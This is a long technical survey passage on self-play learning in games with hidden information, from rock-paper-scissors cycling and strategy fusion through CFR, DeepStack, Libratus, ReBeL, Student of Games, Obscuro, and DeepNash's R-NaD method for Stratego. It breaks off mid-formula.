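With very small steps, the path closes into a loop. If r, p and s are the probabilities of Rock, Paper and Scissors, then Rock earns s − p against the current strategy, Paper earns r − s and Scissors earns p − r. These payoffs are also the relative growth rates of the three probabilities, and they add up to zero, so the product r · p · s never changes. It starts at 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.036, but at the equilibrium it is 1/27, or about 0.037, so the agent can never get there. Larger steps make the product shrink, which is why the path in the table spirals outwards.

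Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved this for a broad family of learning rules with infinitely small steps. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every move, then from almost any start the strategies keep returning arbitrarily close to where they began. The strategies can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium involves no randomness. Their average over time still approaches an equilibrium as long as the game stays fixed, but *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that the average can fail to converge when the payoffs change periodically.

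### When the best move is a mixture

Every Go position has a move that stays best even if the opponent knows it is coming. Hiding a single move can remove this property. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) illustrates this with matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails and the first player wins if the choices match. If the second player can see the first player's coin, they always choose the opposite side, but if the coin is hidden, they have to choose heads and tails equally often, because the first player could exploit any preference.

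AlphaGo Zero's training pushes the policy towards a single move, because with more simulations the search concentrates its visits on the move with the highest value. In matching pennies with hidden coins, the safe strategy is to play heads and tails equally often. Training this way replaces that mixture with a single move, which loses every time to an opponent who can predict it. The move values don't show what the right mixture is, because both moves are worth the same at the equilibrium.

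Randomness also makes learning noisier. Fan and Farina note that randomness in single-agent training mostly serves exploration and fades as the agent improves, while in games with hidden information it is a permanent part of good play. A common method of judging a move by how the rest of the game goes therefore stays noisy even with a perfect value network, because later random choices also affect the result.

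### A position without a value of its own

Matching pennies has an obvious solution, so it hides a further problem. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving Scissors counts double. Anna writes down her move, and Ben then chooses without seeing it. These are Anna's payoffs:

| Anna's move | Ben plays Rock | Ben plays Paper | Ben plays Scissors |
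|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| **Scissors** | −2 | +2 | 0 |

In equilibrium both players choose Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%. Each of Anna's moves then earns 0 on average. Suppose Anna uses a search like AlphaGo Zero's that looks one move ahead and evaluates the three positions she can reach with a perfectly trained value network. The network returns 0 for all three. The search can't recover the equilibrium percentages from these values, because always playing Rock would score just as well.

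If Anna did always play Rock, Ben would learn to play Paper, and the position after Rock would be worth −1. The value of each position depends on how often she chooses the other moves:

| Anna's mixture (Rock, Paper, Scissors) | Ben's reply | Value after Rock | After Paper | After Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | Equilibrium mixture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | Paper | −1 | 0 | +2 |
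| One-third each | Rock | 0 | +1 | −2 |

The position after Scissors can be worth +2, 0 or −2 to Anna even though she wrote the same move each time, so the network has no stable target to learn. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) concludes that AlphaZero's kind of search is unsound in such games because the value of an action may depend on the probability of choosing it.

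In poker, the value of a large bet with a strong hand depends on how the player would bet with a weak one. If the player never bluffs, a careful opponent folds and the strong hand wins little. The value of a position also depends on each player's beliefs about the other's beliefs, as *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) points out. One solution is to include these beliefs in the position, which is then called a public belief state.

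The same dependence can make a technique that works in Go fail when information is hidden. KataGo's developers start some training games from chosen positions, which does not change the best move in Go. With hidden information, it changes how likely each hidden situation is when a player has to choose, which can shift the equilibrium. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which this happens, and greatly reduces the error by giving the network an extra input that marks whether a game began from the normal start.

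### Searching as if the cards were visible

When information is hidden, a player has to use the same strategy in all the situations they cannot tell apart. A program that guesses the hidden cards many times, searches each guess as if everyone could see them, and plays the move with the best average fails because the search can choose a different strategy for each guess. This error is called strategy fusion.

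*Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) demonstrates this failure with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player has a fourth option, Leave, which loses 0.6 points. Leaving is a mistake, because the first player can average 0 by playing the other three moves equally often. But the search assumes that the second player sees the first player's move and plays whatever beats it. Rock, Paper and Scissors then all appear to be worth −1, so the search chooses Leave and loses 0.6 points.

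Strategy fusion can also make a player overestimate their own options. Suppose a card lies face down, and a player can either take 0.9 points now or wait and guess its colour for +1 or −1. In each imagined case the colour is known and the guess is always correct, so waiting looks worth 1 when it is worth 0. Imagining more cards doesn't help, because the same error occurs with each one. Arjonilla and colleagues reduce the error by keeping the information hidden for the first few moves of the search. In a finite game, keeping it hidden to the end removes the error but makes the search take much more computation.

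Yet the shortcut has produced expert-level programs for the card games bridge and skat. Long, Sturtevant and colleagues investigated why in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* (2010). They generated artificial games with varying properties and played the shortcut against an equilibrium strategy, with 10,000 games for each combination of properties. The shortcut did worst when late decisions could still change the result, because the search then works as if every important choice could wait until more information is available. It also matters how quickly players learn the hidden information, since every play in bridge and skat reveals a card, while a bet in poker reveals none.

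In skat, the shortcut lost very little. About 15% of games are still undecided with three rounds of play left, and in those the shortcut lost 0.42 tournament points per deal compared with a near-equilibrium strategy. That is about 11 points over a tournament of 180 deals, where the standard deviation from luck and everything else is 778. The estimate covers only the last three rounds, so errors earlier in the game could add to the loss.

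### Averaging past strategies

The three main ways to stabilise self-play are averaging past strategies, training against a population of opponents, and regularisation. Regularisation adds a penalty that keeps a policy random or close to a reference policy, which can move the latest policy itself towards an equilibrium. Lanier and colleagues list R-NaD, which DeepMind used for Stratego, and magnetic mirror descent among these regularisation methods.

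The oldest averaging method is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, each player chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the players' averages converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

It is essential that the agent respond to the average of its past strategies. In the version of rock-paper-scissors with double stakes, an agent that responds only to its latest strategy still cycles from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back. Its average approaches one-third for each move, the wrong mixture, with an exploitability of ⅓. Fictitious play, which responds to the average, starts from Rock and stays with each move for longer as the average covers more rounds. After 20 rounds its average is 40% Rock, 35% Paper and 25% Scissors, with an exploitability of 0.15. After 50 rounds, exploitability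 falls to 0.10.

In a game with several moves, the average policy must weight each past strategy by how often it reaches a given decision. Suppose one strategy reaches a decision in 90% of games and always bets there, while another reaches it in 10% and always folds. A player who picks one of the two at random before each game will bet in 90% of the cases where the decision comes up, so the average policy must also bet 90% of the time there. A plain average of the two policies would give 50%.

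Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) handles this by learning the average from examples. Each agent has two networks, each with its own memory:

- The best-response network learns to predict the payoff of each action from a memory of recent games, and chooses the action with the highest prediction.
- The average network learns to imitate the agent's own past best responses. Its memory holds a random sample from the whole of training, so early moves are as likely to be in it as recent ones.

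Before each game, the agent chooses the average network with 90% probability and the best-response network with 10%. It must sometimes use the best-response network because only those games supply new examples for the average network. Opponents choose the same way, so the best-response network learns to beat players who mostly use their average strategies.

Heinrich and Silver tested NFSP on Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. NFSP's exploitability fell to 0.06. When they replaced the average network's memory with a window of recent moves, training diverged. AlphaGo Zero's replay window is designed to discard the moves of weaker players, but fictitious play needs those old moves to keep its average correct.

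They also tried DQN, a standard method that DeepMind had used to learn video games. As they expected, its strategy was highly exploitable, since it always chose the same action in a given situation. Averaging its past strategies did not bring it close to an equilibrium either. DQN's agents played only their latest strategies against each other, so their training data came from a narrow and fast-changing range of situations.

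NFSP learned to play limit Texas hold'em, a full-size form of poker with fixed bet sizes, without poker-specific features. It lost to each of the top three programs from a 2014 competition, by 52, 17 and 14 mbb per hand. One mbb is a thousandth of the big blind, a forced bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 mbb per hand. NFSP was therefore a strong player, but still weaker than programs built on expert knowledge. Most of those programs relied on regret minimisation, another method whose average strategy approaches an equilibrium.

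### Populations of opponents

Instead of blending its past strategies into one, a program can keep them as separate opponents and choose how often to train against each. The double oracle algorithm does this in small games. Suppose both players begin with Rock as their only strategy in ordinary rock-paper-scissors:

1. With only Rock available, the equilibrium is Rock. The best response from the full game is Paper, so the algorithm adds Paper.
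2. With Rock and Paper available, the equilibrium is always Paper, and the algorithm adds Scissors.
3. With all three available, the equilibrium is one-third each. No strategy in the full game does better against it, so the algorithm stops.

The algorithm could not cycle because it kept Rock when it added Paper, and kept both when it added Scissors. It had to collect every strategy in rock-paper-scissors, but in many larger games an equilibrium requires only a small fraction of the strategies.

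*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to games too large for exact best responses. Its method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts with a random policy for each player. It plays the policies against one another to fill in a table of average payoffs, then uses the table to calculate how often each opponent should appear. It trains a new network by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn in those proportions, adds it to the population, and repeats. The opponents stay fixed while the new network trains, so training it is an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

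The choice of proportions turns PSRO into several older methods:

| Opponents that the new policy trains against | Method |
|---|---|
| The other player's current, still-learning policy | Ordinary self-play |
| The most recent finished policy | Repeated best response |
| All earlier policies equally often | Fictitious play |
| Earlier policies in their equilibrium proportions | Double oracle |

Lanctot and colleagues showed that agents can badly overfit to the partner or opponent they trained with. In a simple game of laser tag, they trained pairs of agents in separate runs that differed only in their random numbers, then paired agents from different runs. The average reward fell by 34% on a small map and by 72% on a larger one, where the agents saw less of their surroundings. With a parallel version of PSRO, the drops were only 5.5% and 15%.

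In Leduc hold'em, PSRO's exploitability fell faster than NFSP's at first but levelled off at a higher value. PSRO won more against weak fixed opponents, probably because its policies were trained to exploit other policies. The researchers suggest that NFSP gets closer to an equilibrium because it can learn the right mixture of actions at each decision, whereas PSRO picks a whole policy before the game and keeps to it.

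PSRO also requires a lot of computation. Each new network has to learn the game again, and with n players and K policies each, the table has K^n entries. Recent variants include *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), the second of which uses language models to write the policies as programs.

### Why cycles are thickest at middling skill

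Cycles also exist in games without hidden information. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In the proof, both players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, then look up in a fixed table which of them should win. Players can signal at least 1,000 bits before the result is settled, which is enough to distinguish 2^1000 strategies with any pattern of wins and losses between them.

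Nobody would play these strategies, and they are weak. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that this is typical. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height stands for skill and width for the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everyone. It is widest in the middle, where players have many styles, each with weaknesses that another style can exploit. It narrows again at the highest skill levels, where players have fewer weaknesses, so style matters less and skill decides most games.

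To test this, they collected about 1,000 strategies for each of several games, mostly by running tree searches with different depths and random numbers, including some searches that tried to lose. All the real games they tested had the expected shape, including Go on a 3 by 3 board, Connect Four and StarCraft II. Games invented for theory often did not. In Blotto, for example, where players secretly divide their forces between battlefields, the cycles kept growing with skill. However, a few search programs on tiny boards cover only a small part of the possible strategies, and the StarCraft strategies came from a trained system, so the evidence that full-size games have this shape is weaker than the proof that they contain long cycles.

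The same collections of strategies show why a population helps. The researchers started with a few of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest one that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through the same strategies in every real game. Above a critical size, training reached the strongest strategies in almost all of these games, because the population covered enough styles that a new strategy could not succeed merely by exploiting one of them. There is no practical way to calculate this size in advance for a large game, but it should be smaller for agents that start out stronger, for example by imitating human players, because they begin above the widest part of the spinning top.

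## How did poker programs learn from hands they dealt themselves?

Like fictitious play, the strongest poker programs avoid cycling by averaging their past strategies. But they choose each new strategy by shifting towards the actions that would have earned more in earlier rounds, rather than by switching to a best response. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced this method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in 2007. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) reports that every recent milestone in computer poker had used a form of CFR.

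### Learning from regret

The regret for an action is how much more a player would have earned by always choosing it instead of what they played. A rule called regret matching turns these totals into the next strategy. If R(a) is the total regret for action a so far, and R⁺(a) is the same number with negative values replaced by zero, the next probability of a is

x(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ_b R⁺(b)

If no action has positive regret, the usual choice is to play all actions equally often.

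Consider again the version of rock-paper-scissors in which results involving Scissors count double, where equilibrium play is 40% Rock, 40% Paper and 20% Scissors. Both players start with one-third each. The game is the same for both, so their strategies stay identical. Each cell lists the numbers for Rock, Paper and Scissors in that order:

| Round | Strategy | Payoff of each move against it | Total regret afterwards |
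|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, −0.33, 0 | 0.33, −0.33, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −2 | 0.33, 0.67, −2 |
| 3 | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | −0.67, 0.33, 0.67 | −0.33, 1, −1.33 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 2 | −1.33, 1, 0.67 |

A strategy earns 0 on average against itself, so each move's payoff is also its regret for that round. After the first round only Rock has positive regret, so both players choose Rock in the second. Paper would have won that round, so its total regret rises to twice Rock's, and in the third round both players choose Paper twice as often as Rock.

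The individual strategies do not converge. The fourth one always plays Paper and has an exploitability of 2. But the average of the four plays Rock 42% of the time, Paper 50% and Scissors 8%, and its exploitability is only 0.25. This equals the largest total regret, Paper's 1, divided by the four rounds, because Paper's total regret is what it would have won against all four strategies, or four times what it wins against their average.

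The average therefore approaches equilibrium if the regrets grow more slowly than the number of rounds T. Regret matching guarantees this, because no total regret can exceed

Δ · √A · √T

where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs and A is the number of actions. With Δ = 4 and A = 3, the average's exploitability is at most 6.9/√T, or about 0.07 after 10,000 rounds. Progress is not steady, and in this example the exploitability rises to 0.37 after the fifth round.

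A similar argument works when the two players have different roles. If each player's regret is at most ε per round, no fixed strategy would have earned Anna or Ben more than ε per round above their actual winnings. Anna's winnings are Ben's losses, so their actual winnings cancel when we add the two limits. The players' average strategies are therefore within 2ε of an equilibrium.

### From one decision to a whole game

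A poker player makes decisions at many information sets, and CFR keeps separate regrets for each one. At information set I, the regret for action a is

R(I, a) = Σ_t [v_t(I, a) − v_t(I)]

Here v_t(I), the counterfactual value of I in round t, is the player's expected payoff from I onwards, multiplied by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to I if the player always tried to reach it. The value v_t(I, a) is the same except that the player chooses a at I. Suppose the cards and the opponent lead to a decision with probability 0.1, where calling a bet earns three chips and the current strategy earns one. The regret for calling then rises by 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2.

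The formula leaves out the player's own probability of reaching the decision. Otherwise, a player who stopped entering a situation would also stop learning how to play it. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the regrets at the separate information sets, so making each of those small is enough to make the whole-game regret small.

CFR is self-play in the sense that both players use the program's own current strategies and improve against each other. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, CFR in its basic form works through every possible action in every round instead of playing single games, and stores its results in a table instead of a neural network. It also plays the average of all its strategies instead of the latest one.

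The table limits the size of game that CFR can solve. Heads-up (two-player) limit hold'em has just under 10^14 decision points, and the program Cepheus essentially solved it in 2015. No-limit hold'em is far too large for a table, so programs for it used abstraction, which treats similar hands and bets as identical to make the game small enough for CFR. One of them, Claudico, lost to professionals by 91 mbb per hand in 2015.

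A later test, local best response, showed how much abstraction-based programs can lose. It is given a program's action probabilities and chooses its own actions assuming that nobody will bet again. It won more than 3,000 mbb per hand from each of four such programs, at least four times what a player loses by always folding.

### DeepStack

DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid et al., 2017) computes its strategy as it plays, not for the whole game in advance. At every decision, it runs CFR on the next few actions and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the positions that follow. The value of a poker position depends on how the players reached it, so the network receives each player's range, which is the probability that the player holds each possible hand. It returns a value for every hand.

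The researchers trained the first network on 10 million random situations with four public cards on the table. They drew random ranges for both players and used CFR to solve each situation to the end of the hand. They then trained a second network on a million random situations with three public cards, using the first network to evaluate the positions at the end of the search. Generating the training data took over 175 processor-core years and half a GPU-year.

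DeepStack's network learned from randomly generated poker situations instead of DeepStack's own hands, so better play did not lead to better training data. The DeepStack paper describes this as learning from self-play, but the self-play took place only while each situation was being solved.

In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. It won by 492 mbb per hand, or 486 ± 40 after a correction for luck. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. The result is a less certain measure of how DeepStack compares with top human play, because only 11 players completed the full 3,000 hands and prizes went only to the best three, so the others may have had little reason to play carefully. DeepStack beat the 11 who finished by 394 mbb per hand, and the best of them lost by 70 ± 119.

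DeepStack took about three seconds per action on one graphics card. An attack called local best response could not exploit it and lost at least 350 thousandths of a big blind per hand, though a stronger attack might succeed.

### Safe search and Libratus

Computing a new strategy in the middle of a hand can make a good strategy worse. In the double-stakes game, suppose Ben calculates that Anna plays Rock 40.2% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 19.8%, which is almost the equilibrium. If he treats these frequencies as fixed, he will always play Paper, because it earns him 0.006 points on average while his other two moves lose 0.004 each. Anna can then win 2 points every time by playing Scissors.

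One solution is to give Anna an extra choice in Ben's calculation. After each move she might have made, she can either continue or stop and collect what she could have earned against Ben's original strategy. If Ben always played Paper, she would continue with Scissors, so his calculation no longer favours Paper. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) calls this a gadget game and defines search as safe if it does not make the original strategy more exploitable. Solving the gadget game guarantees safety only if the solution is accurate enough.

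Libratus used a precomputed strategy early in a hand, then used this kind of search to calculate a more detailed one as the hand neared its end. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes how to repeat the search as the hand continues. If an opponent makes a bet that is not in the abstraction, the program can solve the situation with the actual bet instead of treating it as the nearest bet in the abstraction. Libratus also repaired gaps in its precomputed strategy overnight.

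In January 2017, Libratus beat four specialists in heads-up poker by 147 ± 39 mbb per hand. This margin is smaller than DeepStack's, but the two programs faced different opponents, so it does not show that Libratus was weaker. Libratus computed a strategy before the match through self-play with CFR, but it did not have a network that improved through its own games.

### Deep CFR replaces the table

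Deep CFR uses a neural network to predict the regrets that CFR would otherwise store. In each round, it samples many hands, trying every action for one player but picking just one possibility each time for the opponent and the cards. The network learns from these samples and generalises to similar situations. A second network learns the average strategy.

Brown, Lerer and their colleagues tested Deep CFR on a shortened form of limit hold'em with over a billion information sets, using a network with fewer than 100,000 weights. Deep CFR's exploitability fell to 37 mbb per hand, compared with 47 for neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). In full limit hold'em, it beat NFSP by 43 mbb per hand but lost by 11 to a CFR program that grouped the decisions into 330 million categories. Deep CFR therefore played nearly as well as a program with a large table, without needing experts to decide which hands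 were similar.

Deep CFR also needed its old data. When the researchers replaced its random sample of past rounds with a window of recent ones, exploitability began to rise once the memory was full, much as it had with NFSP. Training a new network from scratch in each round also worked better than continuing to train the old one, which ended about 50% more exploitable. The researchers suspect that a network gets stuck when its targets keep changing. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) removed the second network, which learned the average strategy, and so avoided its errors. This version can store the regret network from each round and pick one at random before a hand, which produces the average strategy without having to learn it.

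### Pluribus and the missing guarantee

CFR's guarantee does not extend to six players. The problem already arises with three players, because Anna's regret depends on what Ben and Clara did together in each round. Suppose Ben was aggressive only in rounds when Clara was cautious. Averaging their strategies separately loses this connection, so Anna's low regret does not guarantee that she would do well against the two averages.

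Pluribus, the six-player program that beat elite professionals, used both self-play and search. It first trained a small population of strategies without search. During a game, it looked a limited number of actions ahead, then assumed that each player would choose one of these strategies for the rest of the hand. Because opponents had this choice, Pluribus was less likely to settle on a plan that worked against only one way of playing. But each extra strategy requires more computation during search, and the search does not improve the strategies for later games.

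### ReBeL closes the loop

ReBeL, which Brown and colleagues presented in 2020, is the closest poker counterpart to AlphaGo Zero. Its networks guide the search and learn from the results. To make this possible, ReBeL defines a position to include the probabilities of the hands each player might hold, given what everyone at the table has seen.

Suppose two players each receive one card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version of the game, only a referee sees the cards. On their turn, a player announces how likely they would be to choose each action with each of the 52 cards, and the referee picks an action at random using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card. The best strategies are the same as in the original game, but the players have no private information.

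Each action changes what everyone can infer. Suppose Anna is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and announces that she always bets with the strong one and bets a quarter of the time with the weak one. If the referee then bets, the probability that she has the strong hand is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8

The public information together with these probabilities forms a public belief state. In a two-player zero-sum game each such state has a single value, so a network can learn it. But even in the one-card game, an announcement contains 156 probabilities, too many for an ordinary tree search over announcements. ReBeL therefore searches with CFR. Its self-play loop has five steps:

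1. **Build.** From the current public belief state, the program builds a tree that extends to the end of the betting round.
2. **Search.** CFR repeatedly updates both players' strategies in the tree. Each update changes the beliefs at the end of the tree, so the value network evaluates those positions again.
3. **Record.** The average values from the search become training targets for the value network, and the average strategies become targets for the policy network.
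4. **Continue.** The program picks one CFR update at random, uses its strategies to choose a position at the end of the tree, and searches again from there. Some random actions by one player add variety.
5. **Train.** The networks learn from the new targets and guide later searches.

| | AlphaGo Zero | ReBeL |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Stones on the board and recent moves | Public information and the probability of each private hand |
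| Value output | One number | One number for each possible hand |
| Search | Monte Carlo tree search | CFR |
| Value target | Result of the game | Average values from the search |
| Policy target | Shares of visits | Average strategy from the search |

In games without hidden information, ReBeL is similar to AlphaZero but uses a different search algorithm. In two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, it provably approaches an equilibrium if its networks learn accurately enough and it runs enough CFR updates.

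A human opponent does not reveal their strategy, so ReBeL again stops at a random CFR update and assumes that both players follow the strategies from that update. In the double-stakes game, it may play Rock with certainty in any one round, which is safe as long as it does so in only 40% of rounds. ReBeL does not need the extra choices of a gadget game, because even an opponent who knows the method cannot predict which update it will pick.

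Brown and colleagues also compared learning from self-play with learning from random situations. In a shortened form of no-limit hold'em, the self-play network reached about the same exploitability as 125 rounds of CFR on the whole game. A network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful. Brown and colleagues liken training on random situations to learning Go from randomly placed stones. DeepStack had made such training work by grouping similar hands and generating more realistic ranges.

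In full heads-up no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, who had done best of the four professionals against Libratus, by 165 mbb per hand over 7,500 hands, after correcting for luck. The standard error was 69, so the win is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain and it came against only one person. Against an older program, BabyTartanian8, ReBeL won by 9 mbb per hand, compared with 63 for Libratus. ReBeL's achievement was to reach a very high level with much less poker knowledge, but these matches do not show that it was stronger than Libratus.

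As with AlphaGo Zero, most of the computing went into generating data. ReBeL used 90 machines with eight GPUs each for self-play and one machine for training. The researchers still limited the bet sizes by hand, so the program considered at most nine actions.

### One algorithm for four games

In *Student of Games*, Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) extended this kind of loop to games with and without hidden information. They trained separate networks for chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a player who reveals their location only occasionally.

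Student of Games (SoG) starts with a small search tree, then alternates between improving the strategies in it with CFR and running simulations that add new positions. The simulations select moves using an equal mix of the CFR strategy and a rule resembling AlphaGo Zero's. The search adds one promising move at a time in Go and chess, while in poker and Scotland Yard it adds all the moves at once because good play may require mixing several.

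SoG's networks learn from complete self-play games and from extra searches of positions that came up inside earlier searches. The extra searches give them examples from lines of play that neither player chose. Unlike ReBeL, SoG makes its search safe with a gadget game, so it can search longer in a match than it did in training without losing its guarantee.

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| Go | Won 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero |
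| Chess | Stronger than Stockfish 8 with one second per move, weaker than AlphaZero |
| Poker (heads-up no-limit hold'em) | Beat the program Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb per hand |
| Scotland Yard | Won 55% of games against PimBot, the best earlier program |

In Go, SoG was about 900 Elo weaker than AlphaZero, based on its win rate, even though it used 16,000 simulations per move against AlphaZero's 8,000. It was still more than 1,100 Elo stronger than Pachi, the program used for comparison with the original AlphaGo. Schmid and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's search is more efficient when everything is visible. CFR repeatedly returns to every position in its tree, whereas each AlphaZero simulation follows a single path.

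SoG's generality may have weakened its poker play too, since ReBeL reported a larger margin over Slumbot, 45 mbb per hand. The strongest argument for SoG's method comes from Scotland Yard, where it used only 400 simulations per search. PimBot used 10 million, but it guessed the hidden location and then searched as if the guess were correct.

### Search with regularisation

Regularisation offers another way to keep search from overreacting to small errors in its beliefs. In Ben's earlier calculation, an advantage of 0.01 points for Paper was enough to make him play it every time. Suppose he instead maximises

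Σ_a y(a) · q(a) − η · KL(y, y₀)

where q(a) is the value of action a, y₀ is his original strategy, and KL measures how far the new strategy y departs from it. With η = 0.1 and an original strategy of 40% Rock, 40% Paper and 20% Scissors, the answer is about 38.4%, 42.4% and 19.2%. The exploitability is then about 0.08 instead of 2.

*Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023) proposed regularising games over public belief states. Strong regularisation changes the equilibrium, but methods that gradually weaken it can compete with CFR in small games. In 2026, Gravel applied this approach to no-limit hold'em. It beat Slumbot by significantly more than ReBeL and SoG did, with a tenth of the training samples and 1/32 of the search budget. It can also start a search at any point in a hand.

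In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) use the same learning algorithm before and during a game. The program first trains a network through self-play to learn a strategy for the whole game. At each decision, a second network generates possible hidden situations that fit what the player has seen, and the program continues its self-play training from those situations. After the game, it discards the changes to the first network, because improving its play in one situation can make it worse in others.

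In large versions of Battleship, where players search for each other's hidden ships, the strategy with extra training won over 80% of games against the original. The opponent received the same additional computing time for general training, so the gain came from focusing the training on the current situation. The method also improved play more than the single-step update used in the Stratego program Ataraxos.

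In small games where Kubicek and colleagues could measure exploitability, the extra training greatly improved weak strategies but sometimes made the best ones slightly worse. They attribute the decline to noisy estimates and too little time to finish each calculation. In the large games, an unsafe version often won more than the safe one, but beating one opponent does not show that a strategy has become less exploitable.

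### When there are too many beliefs

Methods based on public belief states work best when the number of possible private hands is limited. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) applies a loop similar to SoG's to competitive Pokémon battles, in which each player secretly chooses four of six creatures. The opponent has 15 possible choices, and at most six remain possible after the first two creatures appear.

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. A player often has to consider a million possible positions. The public belief state must also include positions that one player has ruled out but the other has not, and positions that matter only because of what each player thinks the other believes. These sets can contain up to 10^18 positions, compared with about 1.6 million combinations of private hands in heads-up hold'em.

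*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that never constructs the full set. Obscuro keeps a list of the positions that fit its own observations and samples a few hundred for each search. It removes positions from its earlier calculations if everyone knows that everyone has ruled them out. This step can remove something relevant, so the method has no general guarantee of safety. Obscuro then uses a form of CFR to compute mixed strategies while the tree grows.

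Obscuro beat the world's top-ranked player 16–4. It won 97 of 100 completed games against other human players, after the researchers excluded 17 games for reasons such as disconnections or deliberate losses. It ran on consumer hardware.

Obscuro's strength did not come from self-play training. CFR makes the two sides adapt to each other during each search, but Obscuro does not learn from one game to the next. It evaluates positions with the neural network of the ordinary chess program Stockfish 14. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced that network with a simple count of pieces and visible squares, the full version scored 81.9% against the simplified one. The simplified version still scored 55% against the previous best program, so the new search helped even without a strong evaluator. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that reinforcement learning could supply the evaluation in games where no program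 like Stockfish exists.

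## How did self-play first fall short at Stratego and then succeed?

The poker programs that search during play keep a probability for every hand a player might hold. Stratego has far too many possible arrangements of hidden pieces for that. DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) played without search and reached the level of human experts. Ataraxos, a university project from 2025, found a workable way to search and beat the most successful Stratego player in the world by 15 games to 1. Its training cost was a small fraction of DeepNash's.

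### Why poker methods do not carry over

Each player begins by placing 40 pieces on their side of a 10 by 10 board, so that the opponent sees only the blank backs. The aim is to capture the enemy Flag. Most pieces have a rank, from the Scout (2) up to the Marshal (10), and when two pieces fight, the higher rank normally wins. A Spy captures the Marshal if it attacks first. Bombs cannot move, but they defeat every attacker except a Miner. Players usually learn what an enemy piece is only when it fights.

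Some pieces are identical, such as the eight Scouts and six Bombs, so the number of ways to arrange one side is

40! / (8! · 6! · 5! · 4! · 4! · 4! · 3! · 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10^33

A player in Texas hold'em has one of only 1,326 possible two-card hands, so ReBeL's value network can handle each one separately. A Stratego version would need more than 10^33 numbers per player at the start of the game. Fights reduce this count slowly. Ten hidden pieces of ten different kinds can still be arranged in 3.6 million ways.

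The length of the game is another obstacle. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, point out that a game often takes hundreds of moves, with no obvious link between each move and the result. A poker program can search to the end of a betting round, but Stratego has no such natural stages, and a piece still hidden on move 20 may decide the game on move 300. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the technical paper on DeepNash, puts the game tree at about 10^535 nodes, or 10^175 times the size of Go's.

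DeepMind therefore left out search. DeepNash also didn't explicitly guess the opponent's pieces, because Perolat and colleagues thought such guesses would be ineffective, if not impossible, early in the game. A single network had to learn a good mixture of moves for every situation, so its training had to avoid cycling.

### How R-NaD stops the cycling

DeepNash's learning method, Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), relies on regularisation instead of averaging past strategies. It repeats three steps:

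1. **Alter the game.** R-NaD adds a penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy.
2. **Solve the altered game.** The agent trains by self-play on the altered rewards until its policy settles.
3. **Replace the reference.** The settled policy becomes the new reference, and the procedure starts again.

Suppose player 1 chooses action a and player 2 chooses action b. If π₁ and π₂ are their current policies and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reference policies, player 1's altered reward is

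r₁(a, b) − η · log(π₁(a) / ρ₁(a)) + η · log(π₂(b) / ρ₂(b))

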